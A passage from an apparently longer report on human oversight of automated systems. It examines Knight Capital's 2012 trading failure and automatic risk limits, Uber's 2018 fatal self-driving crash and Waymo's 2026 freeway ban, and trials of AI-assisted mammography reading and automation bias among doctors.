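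Knight's staff had one good chance to prevent the loss. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent a group of employees 97 emails that mentioned SMARS and described an error as "Power Peg disabled". The market opened at 9:30, so the staff had almost an hour and a half to investigate. But Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and employees generally did not read such messages when they arrived.

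After the market opened, SMARS turned 212 customer orders into millions of smaller ones, which produced over 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy. It had also sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

Senior staff saw large positions building up as soon as the market opened. Their main monitoring tool relied entirely on a person watching it, because it gave no automatic alerts. It also did not display each account's limits, and it fell behind when trading was heavy. The positions were accumulating in an account that held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where they came from. In one attempt to fix the problem, Knight removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which activated Power Peg on those servers too.

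Averaged over 45 minutes, the loss was about $10.2 million a minute, or $170,000 a second. A team that noticed the problem, diagnosed it and stopped the system within five minutes would still have lost about $51 million. These averages are rough, because the final loss also depended on the prices at which Knight later sold the shares. Faster or more attentive staff could therefore have reduced the loss after the opening, but not to a small amount.

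An automatic limit could have acted much sooner. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the positions accumulated, but had not connected it to anything that could stop trading. The unwanted positions grew by about $2.5 million a second on average, so they would have passed the limit in under a second. Even a $100 million limit would have stopped the orders after about 41 seconds, with a loss of roughly $7 million if positions and losses both grew at their average rates. Such a limit depends only on the size of the positions, so it would have worked without anyone knowing about Power Peg. Knight already had automatic shutdowns of this kind for some of the strategies in one of its trading groups.

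### Limits inside the firm

The SEC had adopted a rule against such failures in November 2010. The Market Access Rule, or Rule 15c3-5, applies to brokers with direct access to exchanges, whether they trade for customers or for themselves. It requires controls that block orders before they reach the market if they would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit. The controls must also block orders that appear to be mistakes because their price or size is out of range or because they duplicate earlier orders.

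Software compares each order with the limits and rejects any that exceed them. People choose the limits, review the controls at least once a year and decide what to do after a rejection. The chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

Where a control is placed matters as much as its threshold. Knight checked orders before they entered SMARS, but had no adequate check on the orders that came out. The SEC suggested comparing the two, which would have revealed that SMARS kept sending orders for customers whose requests it had already filled. Knight's price control stopped SMARS from bidding more than 9.5 per cent above the best market price or selling more than 9.5 per cent below it. But Power Peg's error was in the quantity it traded, and the price control did not cover the 212 orders anyway, because Knight had received them before the market opened.

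European Union law also requires a "kill" function. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, which has applied since January 2018, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its unexecuted orders at once, on every exchange it uses. The cancellation is automatic, but a person usually has to decide to start it. That decision was part of the problem at Knight, where the SEC found that technology staff lacked the clear guidance they needed on when to disconnect a malfunctioning system. A kill function also leaves the firm holding whatever it has already bought, so people still have to decide how to sell it.

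The same regulation also requires firms to limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy, a safeguard that fits Knight's case better. Once the algorithm reaches the limit, the system switches off until a designated employee turns it back on. People are well suited to deciding whether to restart it, since they can take time to investigate while the system is doing no further harm.

### Limits across the market

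Exchanges have their own limits, which apply whatever causes a price to move. American price bands prevent a stock from trading too far from its average price over the previous five minutes. For most shares in large companies, the band is 5 per cent either way during most of the day. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange that lists the stock pauses trading in it for five minutes.

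Circuit breakers stop the whole market. In the United States, except late in the day, trading halts for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 per cent below the previous day's close, and again if the fall reaches 13 per cent. A fall of 20 per cent ends trading for the day. Exchanges and regulators set these levels in advance. During a halt, traders can check their systems, look for news and reconsider their orders. Exchanges phased in the current versions of both safeguards in 2013, in response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when many share prices collapsed and recovered within minutes.

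Market limits would not have been an adequate substitute for a limit inside Knight. The SEC linked Knight's trades to price movements of more than 5 per cent in 75 of the 154 stocks, and some of those movements may have been too gradual to reach a price band that moves with the recent average price. Knight could therefore have built ruinous positions in many stocks without setting off a trading pause.

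### What automatic limits cost

Limits have the same trade-off between misses and false alarms as human overseers. A tight limit blocks legitimate trades, perhaps including those a firm needs to reduce its risk, while a loose one lets more of a faulty program's orders through. A firm whose limits repeatedly block legitimate trades also has a reason to raise them.

A badly chosen limit can make a market less stable. In January 2016, China introduced a circuit breaker that paused trading for 15 minutes when the main share index fell 5 per cent and closed the market for the day at 7 per cent. The two thresholds were so close that investors had reason to sell quickly after the first pause, before the market closed. The market closed early on two of the first four trading days, the second time after less than half an hour of trading. Regulators then suspended the mechanism.

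A trading halt in one market can also disrupt another. On 24 August 2015, American exchanges paused trading nearly 1,300 times, mostly in exchange-traded funds, which hold a set of shares and trade as a single share. Traders price such a fund from the prices of the shares it holds. When trading in some of those shares had paused or not yet begun, traders could not price the fund reliably, and many funds fell much further than the shares they held.

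These cases are a reason to test limits and coordinate them across markets rather than to rely on people. A person watching the same prices would have reacted more slowly and had no better information.

### Why the existing rule did not prevent the failure

The Market Access Rule had been in force for about a year when Knight failed. Knight's compliance department had led an assessment of the firm's controls and concluded that they satisfied the rule. The department had mainly listed the controls and confirmed that they worked as intended. It had not considered what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or noticed that the main monitoring tool could not stop an order.

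Knight had another chance to find the gap after an earlier accident in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to generate real price quotes and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed the system responsible, but did not consider whether it could stop erroneous orders from its other systems.

In March 2012 Knight's chief executive signed the annual certification. By mistake, it stated only that Knight had "processes" to comply with the rule, not that its controls did comply. Eight senior employees had signed similar statements, and all of them believed the firm was compliant. Even if the chief executive had taken more care before signing, the orders would not have been stopped, because someone had to test what happened when a system exceeded its limit to find the missing control.

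Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, without admitting or denying the findings. The case was the first enforcement action under the rule (SEC, 2013). The penalty was small compared with the trading loss, which had already given other brokers a much stronger reason to check their controls.

### What financial regulators now say about human review

In 2026 financial regulators began to say openly that a person cannot check everything an AI system does. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators internationally, considered human checks on individual outputs inadequate for generative AI, the kind that produces text and other content. They considered overall accountability more important, and wanted firms to make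 someone responsible for the integrity of the whole process, as firms would have done before they used AI.

Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, made a similar argument about AI agents, which carry out sequences of actions on their own. In *Agents of change*, a speech given on 30 June, Breeden (2026) said that relying on a person to review every action by an agent was "unlikely to be realistic", and that finance might need more sophisticated rules on governance and accountability. According to a news report carried by Euronext, this was a change of position for the Bank, which had insisted for years that existing frameworks were sufficient.

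Breeden also said that even if each firm stays within its own limits, many firms' agents could respond to the same event in the same way, all selling at once and deepening a fall in prices. The Bank is working with Germany's central bank and the Bank for International Settlements on simulations to find out which features of an agent's design lead to such herding. It is also exploring whether markets need new circuit breakers or kill switches for faulty AI models. The danger is mostly still in the future, since Breeden said that trading firms were using autonomous AI mainly for lower-risk work such as research. But Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reported that the Bank's Financial Policy Committee raised the danger again in November.

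The most detailed guidance on human review is the FSB's *Sound Practices for Responsible Adoption of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a consultation report published in June. It suggests human approval of every decision where accuracy matters more than speed, such as a health insurance claim. For algorithmic trading, it mentions a kill switch. AI agents might need a person's approval for payments above a certain value. The FSB also advises firms to investigate reviewers who approve everything, in case they are rubber-stamping. Machines may do most of the monitoring, but firms and individuals keep "ultimate accountability".

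The final version, published in October, put more weight on human involvement. According to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026), the FSB called for more intensive oversight of higher-risk uses and asked firms to define in advance when an agent must seek approval. It also dropped a suggestion that firms treat agents as "synthetic employees", warning that agents may interpret their goals in unexpected ways. This is compatible with the criticism made in May of human review, because a person who sees only the riskiest actions has more time for each. But the approach depends on choosing the right triggers for approval. A rule requiring approval for every trade above $1 million would have missed Knight's failure, in which the average trade was only about 100 shares.

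Regulators are right to favour accountability, but they also need to require specific controls and check that they work. A firm that must bear the cost of a failure has a reason to build good limits, and a named manager has a reason to ask whether they work. Yet Knight had not connected its limit to its trading system, even though it was accountable under the Market Access Rule and its owners would bear any loss. The loss was enormous, and other investors also traded at distorted prices that morning.

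### What makes trading suitable for automatic limits

Trading firms can measure much of their risk as it builds up. After every trade, software can calculate the dollar size of a position and compare it with a threshold. Every order must also pass through a system that connects the firm to an exchange, and that system can block the order. A firm can usually stop trading for a few minutes without causing a disaster, although it may lose money on the positions it holds.

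Few of the other uses of AI have all these features. An insulin pump comes close, because a dose is a number that engineers can cap, but withholding insulin for too long is also dangerous. A car on a motorway cannot safely stop at any point. When an AI tool misses a bleed on a brain scan, the hospital has no running total to check and may find out only when the patient gets worse. A lender can cap how much it lends in a day, but the cap will not show whether it is turning down applicants unfairly. For a software agent, the size of an action may be a poor guide to the harm, since one short command can delete a company's records.

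## Self-driving cars: monitoring for rare emergencies

On the night of 18 March 2018, a self-driving car that the ride-hailing company Uber was testing struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had put Rafaela Vasquez in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency, but she spent most of the last six seconds before the crash looking down towards her phone. A driver who was watching the road could probably have prevented this death, whereas Knight Capital's staff could not have kept up with their trading system.

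### The last six seconds in Tempe

The timeline below comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates serious transport accidents. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's own driving system, which used cameras, radar and lidar (a sensor that measures distance with laser light).

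| Seconds before impact | Uber's driving system | Vasquez |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the software classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Has just looked down |
| 5.2 | Reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switches several times between "vehicle" and "unknown object" | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Reclassifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path | Looking down |
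| 1.5 | Reclassifies her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane, and plans to steer around it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Predicts a collision with a bicycle and begins a one-second delay before any braking | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Ends the delay, sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Hands over control | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

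The software discarded an object's earlier positions whenever it changed the object's label. It treated unknown objects as stationary and predicted that vehicles and bicycles would travel along their lanes. It therefore tracked Herzberg for more than four seconds without detecting that she was crossing the road. It never classified her as a pedestrian, because Uber had not designed it to account for pedestrians away from a crosswalk. Yet Uber trained its operators to watch for people crossing outside crosswalks, and operators told investigators that they routinely encountered such pedestrians.

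Uber had added the one-second delay because its engineers worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. In that second, the software checked the hazard and the operator could take over, but the software did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the danger remained after the delay, the car would brake hard only if that could prevent the collision entirely. Otherwise, it would slow gradually and sound an alert.

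During that second the car travelled about 60 feet. By a rough calculation from the NTSB's figures, the car was about 73 feet from the point of impact when the delay began, and full braking could have stopped it in about 68 feet. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit Herzberg, but much more slowly. However, Uber's software could use only about three-quarters of the available braking force, and with that limit the collision was already unavoidable.

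The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its system was driving because the two sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to decide between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movements. The factory system avoided the collision in 17 and cut the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three. Volvo had an interest in the result and assumed that its sensors worked perfectly. But when Thatcham Research, a British research centre, restaged the crash on a test track with a dummy, the factory system either avoided the dummy or slowed the car substantially.

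### What an attentive driver could have done

The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, when it was about 243 feet away and Herzberg was entering the lane beside it. From then on, a driver looking at the road would normally have had her in view. The car needed 2.1 seconds to stop from 44 mph. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start to respond.

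A safety driver has a harder decision than an ordinary driver, though. Uber expected its operators to intervene only when a collision was imminent, not whenever the software misidentified something. An operator who saw Herzberg would have had to judge whether the car had recognized her, with no signal from the car that it had not. Waiting to see whether it would brake could have used up much of the available time.

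Vasquez did not get as far as that decision. She looked down for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, once for 26.5 seconds. Her phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip, against Uber's rules. The NTSB blamed automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system less carefully when it rarely fails. Vasquez had completed the same route 73 times with the car driving itself. The vigilance decrement, the gradual loss of attention during long monitoring, does not explain her behaviour well, because the show was already playing when the drive began.

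Uber had reason to expect such behaviour. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators using phones, retrained nine and dismissed the other nine. Cameras recorded its operators, but managers rarely watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings. She had received a reward for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

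Until autumn 2017, each Uber test car carried two people. One watched the road while the other recorded unusual events on a laptop. Uber then removed the second person, which allowed it to run more cars, and gave the driver a tablet for recording events. That left the driver with an extra task and nobody who might spot a hazard or object to the driver using a phone.

### What the NTSB found and recommended

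The NTSB named Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash. It also found that Uber contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising operators ineffectively and doing too little about their complacency. Uber's self-driving division had more than 1,000 employees, but no safety department, no formal safety plan and no manager whose only job was safety. The NTSB also listed as factors that Herzberg had crossed outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs and that Arizona had overseen the testing inadequately.

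Arizona's rules let a human overseer take the place of other scrutiny. Under an order issued less than three weeks before the crash, a company testing cars with nobody inside had to declare in writing that the cars could reach a safe state if the driving system failed. A company with a person in the car did not have to submit anything. Uber's cars always carried an operator, so Arizona never asked how Uber would keep its operators attentive.

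The NTSB recommended that Arizona require every company that tests self-driving cars to submit an application that includes a plan for dealing with inattentive operators, and have experts review the application before granting a permit. It asked the federal road safety regulator to make companies' voluntary safety reports compulsory and to evaluate them. It also asked the association of state motor vehicle administrators to press other states to adopt similar rules, and told Uber to finish setting up a formal safety management system.

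By then Uber had put a second person back in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and reduced the cars' top speed from 45 to 25 mph. It had also removed the braking delay, changed the software to keep an object's earlier positions when its label changed, and solved the radar conflict so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on. In Uber's simulation, the revised software began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact and avoided the collision. Uber had therefore fixed several of these faults without relying on people to pay closer attention.

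### The moral crumple zone

A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) applies the term to a person who takes the blame when an automated system fails, despite having had little control over it. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation but harms the operator.

One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. News reports blamed the operators, who had shut off pumps that were cooling the reactor. But their control room had no direct indicator of the cooling water level, and the reading they relied on was misleading. By contrast, the operators of Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, largely escaped blame. The accidents became public nearly two years after the first overdose, by which time investigators had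 traced them to the manufacturer. Elish therefore expects moral crumple zones to form soon after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has investigated the whole system.

The early response in Tempe fits this pattern. The local police chief soon said that Uber was probably not at fault and that the operator could face charges. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable and, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019), did not explain why. Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation, as reported in Newsday's *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car* (2023).

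But Vasquez had more control than Elish's definition suggests. She could have taken control of the car at once by touching the brake or turning the wheel, and she had time to do it. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an article in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether anyone can reasonably be expected to respond instantly in such a situation. That question would be decisive if Vasquez had been watching the road and had reacted half a second too late, but on the NTSB's figures, an attentive operator did not need to respond instantly.

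The idea of a moral crumple zone fits the way blame was divided better than it fits Vasquez's conduct. She broke a clear rule, and it is reasonable to hold her partly responsible. But Uber designed the delay, disabled the car's factory automatic braking, removed the second operator and neglected its own recordings. It settled with Herzberg's family, lost permission to test in Arizona and closed its Tempe operation, but only Vasquez was convicted. The punishment would have matched the NTSB's account of the causes more closely if prosecutors had also asked who created the conditions for her inattention.

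### Monitoring the driver

Safety drivers are still common. According to a California Assembly analysis, self-driving cars covered more than 9 million test miles in the state in the year to November 2025, slightly more than half of them with a safety driver in the car. Drivers of ordinary cars that can steer and brake for themselves have a similar job, because they must watch the road and take over if the car makes a mistake.

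Driver monitoring systems are meant to keep these people attentive. After the crash, Uber installed a camera that sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds and sent a report to a supervisor. If the chime had sounded three seconds into Vasquez's final glance, she would have had three seconds left before the crash. The car needed about two seconds to stop, so she would have had roughly one second to look up, understand the scene and start braking.

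The system would probably have helped more by acting earlier. In the three minutes before the crash, Vasquez looked down 23 times, and seven of those glances lasted at least three seconds. Repeated chimes might have changed her behaviour, and a supervisor who received the reports could have taken her off the road. A camera can show where drivers are looking, but not whether they understand what they see.

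### Replacing the safety driver

Elish writes that Google's self-driving project, which later became Waymo, concluded that it could not reasonably solve the problem of handing control to a person in difficult situations. Without a driver to take over, a car needs other safeguards, and companies now combine restricted operating areas, automatic fallback manoeuvres and remote staff.

A restricted operating area limits the car to places and conditions its developer has prepared for. Until November 2025, Waymo's permit limited it in Northern California to the San Francisco Peninsula and San Jose, according to CBS News' *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis* (2025). Software can strictly enforce such a boundary, but the boundary does not control what happens inside it. Uber's fleet had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times, and its software still did not account for someone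 crossing between junctions.

A fallback manoeuvre brings the car to a reasonably safe state when the driving system fails or encounters something it cannot handle. The car usually slows and stops, at the side of the road if possible. The manoeuvre can itself cause harm if the software has assessed the situation incorrectly. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human-driven car knocked a pedestrian into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Cruise then lost its Californian permits for driverless testing and commercial service.

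Remote staff can help when a car has stopped or is moving slowly and its software cannot interpret the scene. A person looking through the car's cameras may recognise that a lane is closed or that a police officer is waving traffic through. In the arrangement Waymo described in 2024, staff answer queries sent by the car and may suggest a lane or a path, but the car's software still steers and brakes.

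Delay is one reason to have remote staff advise the car instead of steering it. Suppose video takes a quarter of a second to reach them, they take one and a half seconds to respond, and their command takes another quarter of a second to reach the car. At 65 mph, the car would travel about 190 feet in that time. In Tempe, the software recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact, so a remote driver with this two-second delay could not have responded in time. Remote staff also see only what the cameras show, and they usually haven't followed the journey before they join, much like Bainbridge's operators, who had to take over a process they had not been controlling.

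There are also fewer remote staff than cars. When a power cut disabled traffic lights in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars sent staff requests for confirmation before crossing junctions. Waymo said the requests arrived faster than staff could answer them, and that the waiting cars added to the congestion. Remote staff cannot correct a mistake if the software makes it with high confidence and sends no request.

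### Waymo's record in 2026

Waymo now provides the largest test of driving without a person at the wheel. In its own analyses, the company has found that its cars are in far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers.

These analyses are useful evidence about ordinary driving, but Waymo chose the method and the human drivers used for comparison. Deaths are harder to assess because they are rare, at a little over one per 100 million miles driven in the United States. Counts of injury crashes also leave out dangerous errors that happen not to hurt anyone.

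Waymo's cars made several errors of that kind on freeways. On 18 May 2026, some of them drove into active construction zones. The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses self-driving cars in the state, says restrictions and corrective measures followed. TechCrunch reported that in June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis to stop them from driving into highway construction zones.

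The problem returned in November, when three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. Another appeared to try to get past highway patrol vehicles holding back traffic on Interstate 280. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* (2026) reports that on 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from the state's freeways, calling its driverless operations there an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo replied that the Highway 101 incidents involved no injuries or collisions, according to Paoletto's *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026).

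Waymo then suspended freeway rides everywhere it had offered them. *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026) lists Phoenix, Miami and Austin as well as the company's Californian areas. Its cars continued to carry passengers on city streets. Waymo told Paoletto it was working with the DMV and other state officials to resume freeway service.

The low crash rate and the ban are compatible, because a fleet can injure fewer people than human drivers do and still have a fault that endangers road workers. Because the cars share software, they can also repeat the same mistake, as three did in Burlingame. But a successful software update can correct thousands of cars, whereas correcting one human driver does not correct the others.

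### What software, staff and the regulator each handled

Waymo's software has to avoid collisions by itself, because no one could step in within a second or two. Staff handle problems that allow more time. Under the rules set out in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), companies must answer calls from emergency crews within 30 seconds. Local officials can also close an area, for example around a fire, and companies must direct their cars to leave it within two minutes. The rules also set training and licensing standards for remote drivers and assistants.

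The DMV dealt with the construction-zone fault after Waymo's own corrections had failed. This was systemic oversight, because the DMV acted on a series of incidents without having to watch any car as it drove. The April rules allow it to restrict where a company operates, how fast its cars travel, how many it runs and in what weather. It could therefore take the cars off the roads where the fault was most dangerous without ending the whole service.

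Such a ban comes only after cars have put people at risk. To reduce that risk beforehand, California requires companies to test first with a safety driver and then without one, for at least 50,000 miles at each stage for ordinary cars. Companies must also submit a structured case that the cars are safe. A fault that appears once in a million miles could easily go unseen in 50,000, so the DMV also collects data on system failures, hard braking and immobilised cars once the service is running. The freeway ban will remain until Waymo shows the DMV that its corrections work.

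## Breast cancer screening: expert judgement combined with AI

A radiologist who reads screening mammograms has a much better chance of catching an AI system's mistakes than Uber's safety driver had, because reading the images is the radiologist's job and doesn't require reacting within seconds. But screening finds cancer in only about 5 women in 1,000, and a radiologist may read 50 examinations an hour, so cancers are easy to miss. European screening programmes therefore usually have two radiologists read every mammogram, although many countries are short of radiologists.

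A large Swedish trial showed that AI can safely replace much of the second reading. Smaller experiments showed that doctors often follow an AI system when it is wrong and rarely notice when its performance gets worse. Both findings matter when deciding which safeguards a hospital needs in addition to the human reader.

### How the Swedish trial divided the reading

The MASAI trial took place within Sweden's national screening programme. Between April 2021 and December 2022, software randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or the usual reading by two radiologists without AI. *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading* (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, 2023) describes the procedure.

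The AI system, Transpara, gave each examination in the first group a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The system also flagged roughly the top 1 per cent as extra high risk. Radiologists were to recall these women for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm. If the software failed to produce a score, two radiologists read the examination as usual.

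Radiologists saw the risk score from the start, in their list of cases and beside the image. For scores of 8 to 10, the system also circled suspicious areas, but it hid the circles until the radiologist had looked at the image. The second reader could see the first reader's assessment, as was normal in that region. In both groups, radiologists could refer a difficult case to a meeting where two of them decided together.

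Lång and colleagues wanted to use the bias that many designers try to prevent by hiding an AI system's output. They showed radiologists the score, expecting them to miss fewer cancers when they knew cancer was likely and to raise fewer false alarms when they knew it was unlikely. Detection rates rose sharply with the score. Among the first 40,000 women in the AI group, radiologists found one cancer in about 5,000 examinations with scores of 1 to 7, one in 212 with scores of 8 or 9, and one in 14 with a score of 10.

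### What the trial found

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading* (*The Lancet*, January 2026). The counts of cancers, false alarms and readings come from *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*, an earlier analysis of the same women by Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues (2025).

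| Outcome | AI-supported reading | Two radiologists without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 (6.4 per 1,000 women) | 262 (5.0 per 1,000) |
| Cancers found between screenings | 1.55 per 1,000 | 1.76 per 1,000 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Women recalled who did not have cancer | 772 (1.5%) | 765 (1.4%) |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

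The reading workload fell by 44 per cent in both the interim analysis of 80,000 women and the full trial. Lång and colleagues estimated that the reduction in the interim analysis would have saved one radiologist 4.6 months of work.

Cancers that appear between screenings were 12 per cent less common with AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The data are compatible with anything from 35 per cent fewer to 18 per cent more. The researchers set out to show that AI-supported reading would not increase these cancers by more than 20 per cent, and narrowly succeeded. In Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026), the radiologist Ignacio Miranda Gómez called the 12 per cent reduction a clinically relevant improvement, but the data do not establish that AI reduced these cancers.

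The higher share of cancers found at screening should also be interpreted with care, because finding a harmless cancer raises it as much as finding a dangerous one. Radiologists in the AI group found 76 more cancers at screening, but the rates in the table imply only about 11 fewer between screenings, so most of the additional cancers would probably not have appeared within the follow-up period. Many might have been found at the next screening, when treatment is harder, and some might never have caused harm. Somewhat reassuringly, Hernström and colleagues report that 53 of the additional cancers were invasive and that there was no increase in the lowest-grade tumours confined to the milk ducts. The trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer.

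Radiologists did more than approve the system's flags. They were instructed to recall extra-high-risk cases, but in the interim analysis they recalled only 189 of 490 such women (about 39 per cent), and 136 of those recalled had cancer. Automatically recalling every flagged woman would have added 301 to the 861 whom radiologists recalled from the whole AI group. Some of those 301 may have had cancers that the radiologists wrongly dismissed, but the low false alarm rate depended on people making the final decision.

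### What the trial cannot separate

The trial compared two complete ways of working, which differed in the scores, the circles, the instruction to recall the riskiest cases and the number of readers. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read alone. No group had two radiologists using AI for every case, one radiologist without AI, or AI by itself, so the results cannot show how much of the improvement came from the AI system and how much from the way the hospital organised the reading.

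Studies of other arrangements suggest that the benefit of AI depends on how screening is organised. Hernström and colleagues cite one Swedish and one Hungarian study in which a single reader with AI detected only 4 to 5 per cent more cancers than two readers, compared with 29 per cent more in their own trial. They suggest that the software, the way radiologists used it, or both could explain the difference.

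The trial also cannot settle whether the combination beats the AI system alone, and the experiments analysed by Vaccaro and colleagues give reason to doubt that it does. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) compared Google's mammography system with the first human reader on 115,973 past examinations from Britain's National Health Service (NHS). Of the cancers diagnosed over the following 39 months, the system detected 54 per cent and the reader 44 per cent. The system correctly cleared 94.3 per cent of the healthy women, slightly fewer than the reader's 95.2 per cent. These results come from old images, so they cannot show what would happen if a hospital let the system decide.

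### What happens when the suggestion is wrong

A 2023 experiment by Dratsch and colleagues gives a much worse impression of people working with AI. They asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms and place each in a BI-RADS category, the standard scale for how suspicious a mammogram looks. The radiologists saw suggestions that were presented as an AI's but came from the researchers. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, gives the results by the radiologists' level of experience.

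| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. The gap between the columns exaggerates the harm from bad advice because it also includes the benefit of good advice. The task was also more exacting than deciding whether to recall someone, and nobody's health depended on the answers.

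In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten NHS breast-screening readers, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 cases without AI and again with it at least six weeks later. The researchers deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI system missed. Readers found 71 per cent of these without AI, but only 39 per cent with it. Eye-tracking showed that they also fixed their gaze on these images slightly less often when using AI. The absence of an AI mark had apparently reassured them.

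When experts read scans, an AI system's wrong marks may be less dangerous than its missing ones. In Taib's study, readers became better at clearing healthy women whom the system had wrongly flagged. *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* (2025) tested nine readers on brain scans. When the AI system marked a harmless feature as an aneurysm, the share of scans that inexperienced readers rated as unremarkable fell from 63 to 23 per cent. The ratings of very experienced readers did not change.

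These experiments are compatible with the Swedish trial because they measured different things. Dratsch and Taib measured how people perform when the AI system is wrong, so they included many AI errors in their tests. The trial measured performance over all cases, at the system's ordinary error rate. Suppose 100 women have cancer and the system fails to mark 10 of them. If the missing marks lower readers' detection of those 10 from 71 to 39 per cent, readers miss about three more cancers. They still find more cancers overall if the marks help them find four more among the other 90.

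If the system deteriorates and fails to mark 40 of the 100, the same bias causes readers to miss about 13 cancers, and they would have to find at least 13 more among the remaining 60 to make up for it. A favourable trial result therefore holds only while the system performs about as well as it did in the trial.

Sánchez suggests that AI helps most when it points to a spot that a doctor can quickly inspect. A suggested diagnosis is harder to check, because checking it takes much the same reasoning as making it. In a trial where 50 physicians worked on written cases, those who could consult the language model GPT-4 scored 76 per cent, and those who could not scored 74 per cent. GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. Sánchez's explanation fits these results, but nobody has tested it directly.

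### Doctors rarely noticed a failing system

Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether doctors notice when an AI system deteriorates. They asked 30 physicians and 18 final-year medical students to classify 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the system's suggestions. They told participants that the system had been 96 per cent accurate in validation. Its suggestions were right for nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the next ten and none of the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound wave also came from a different recording, another sign that something was wrong.

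Participants' accuracy fell from 81 per cent in the first block to 58 per cent in the last. From the second block on they did better than the system, so they must have overridden some of its wrong suggestions. But they did worse than people working without it. By the third block the suggestions were no more accurate than chance, and participants would have done best to ignore them. In the last block, anyone who realised that every suggestion was wrong could have scored 100 per cent by choosing the opposite.

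Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

Half the participants had to classify each sound before they saw the suggestion. Psychologists often recommend this to keep people thinking for themselves, but it did not help. In the last block, this group scored 52 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for those who saw the suggestion first. Their first answers had not become significantly less accurate, so they must have abandoned correct answers after seeing wrong advice. Their confidence in their own judgement also fell, and it fell sooner than their trust in the system. Schlicker and colleagues think the advertised accuracy of 96 per cent may have led participants to doubt themselves instead of the system.

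A real system would probably not fail so fast or so completely, and a doctor would also have information from the patient and other test results. But a doctor would be busier, and a slower decline might be harder to notice. Forming a judgement first could still help in other tasks, which the experiment does not rule out, but a hospital should not rely on the method without testing it.

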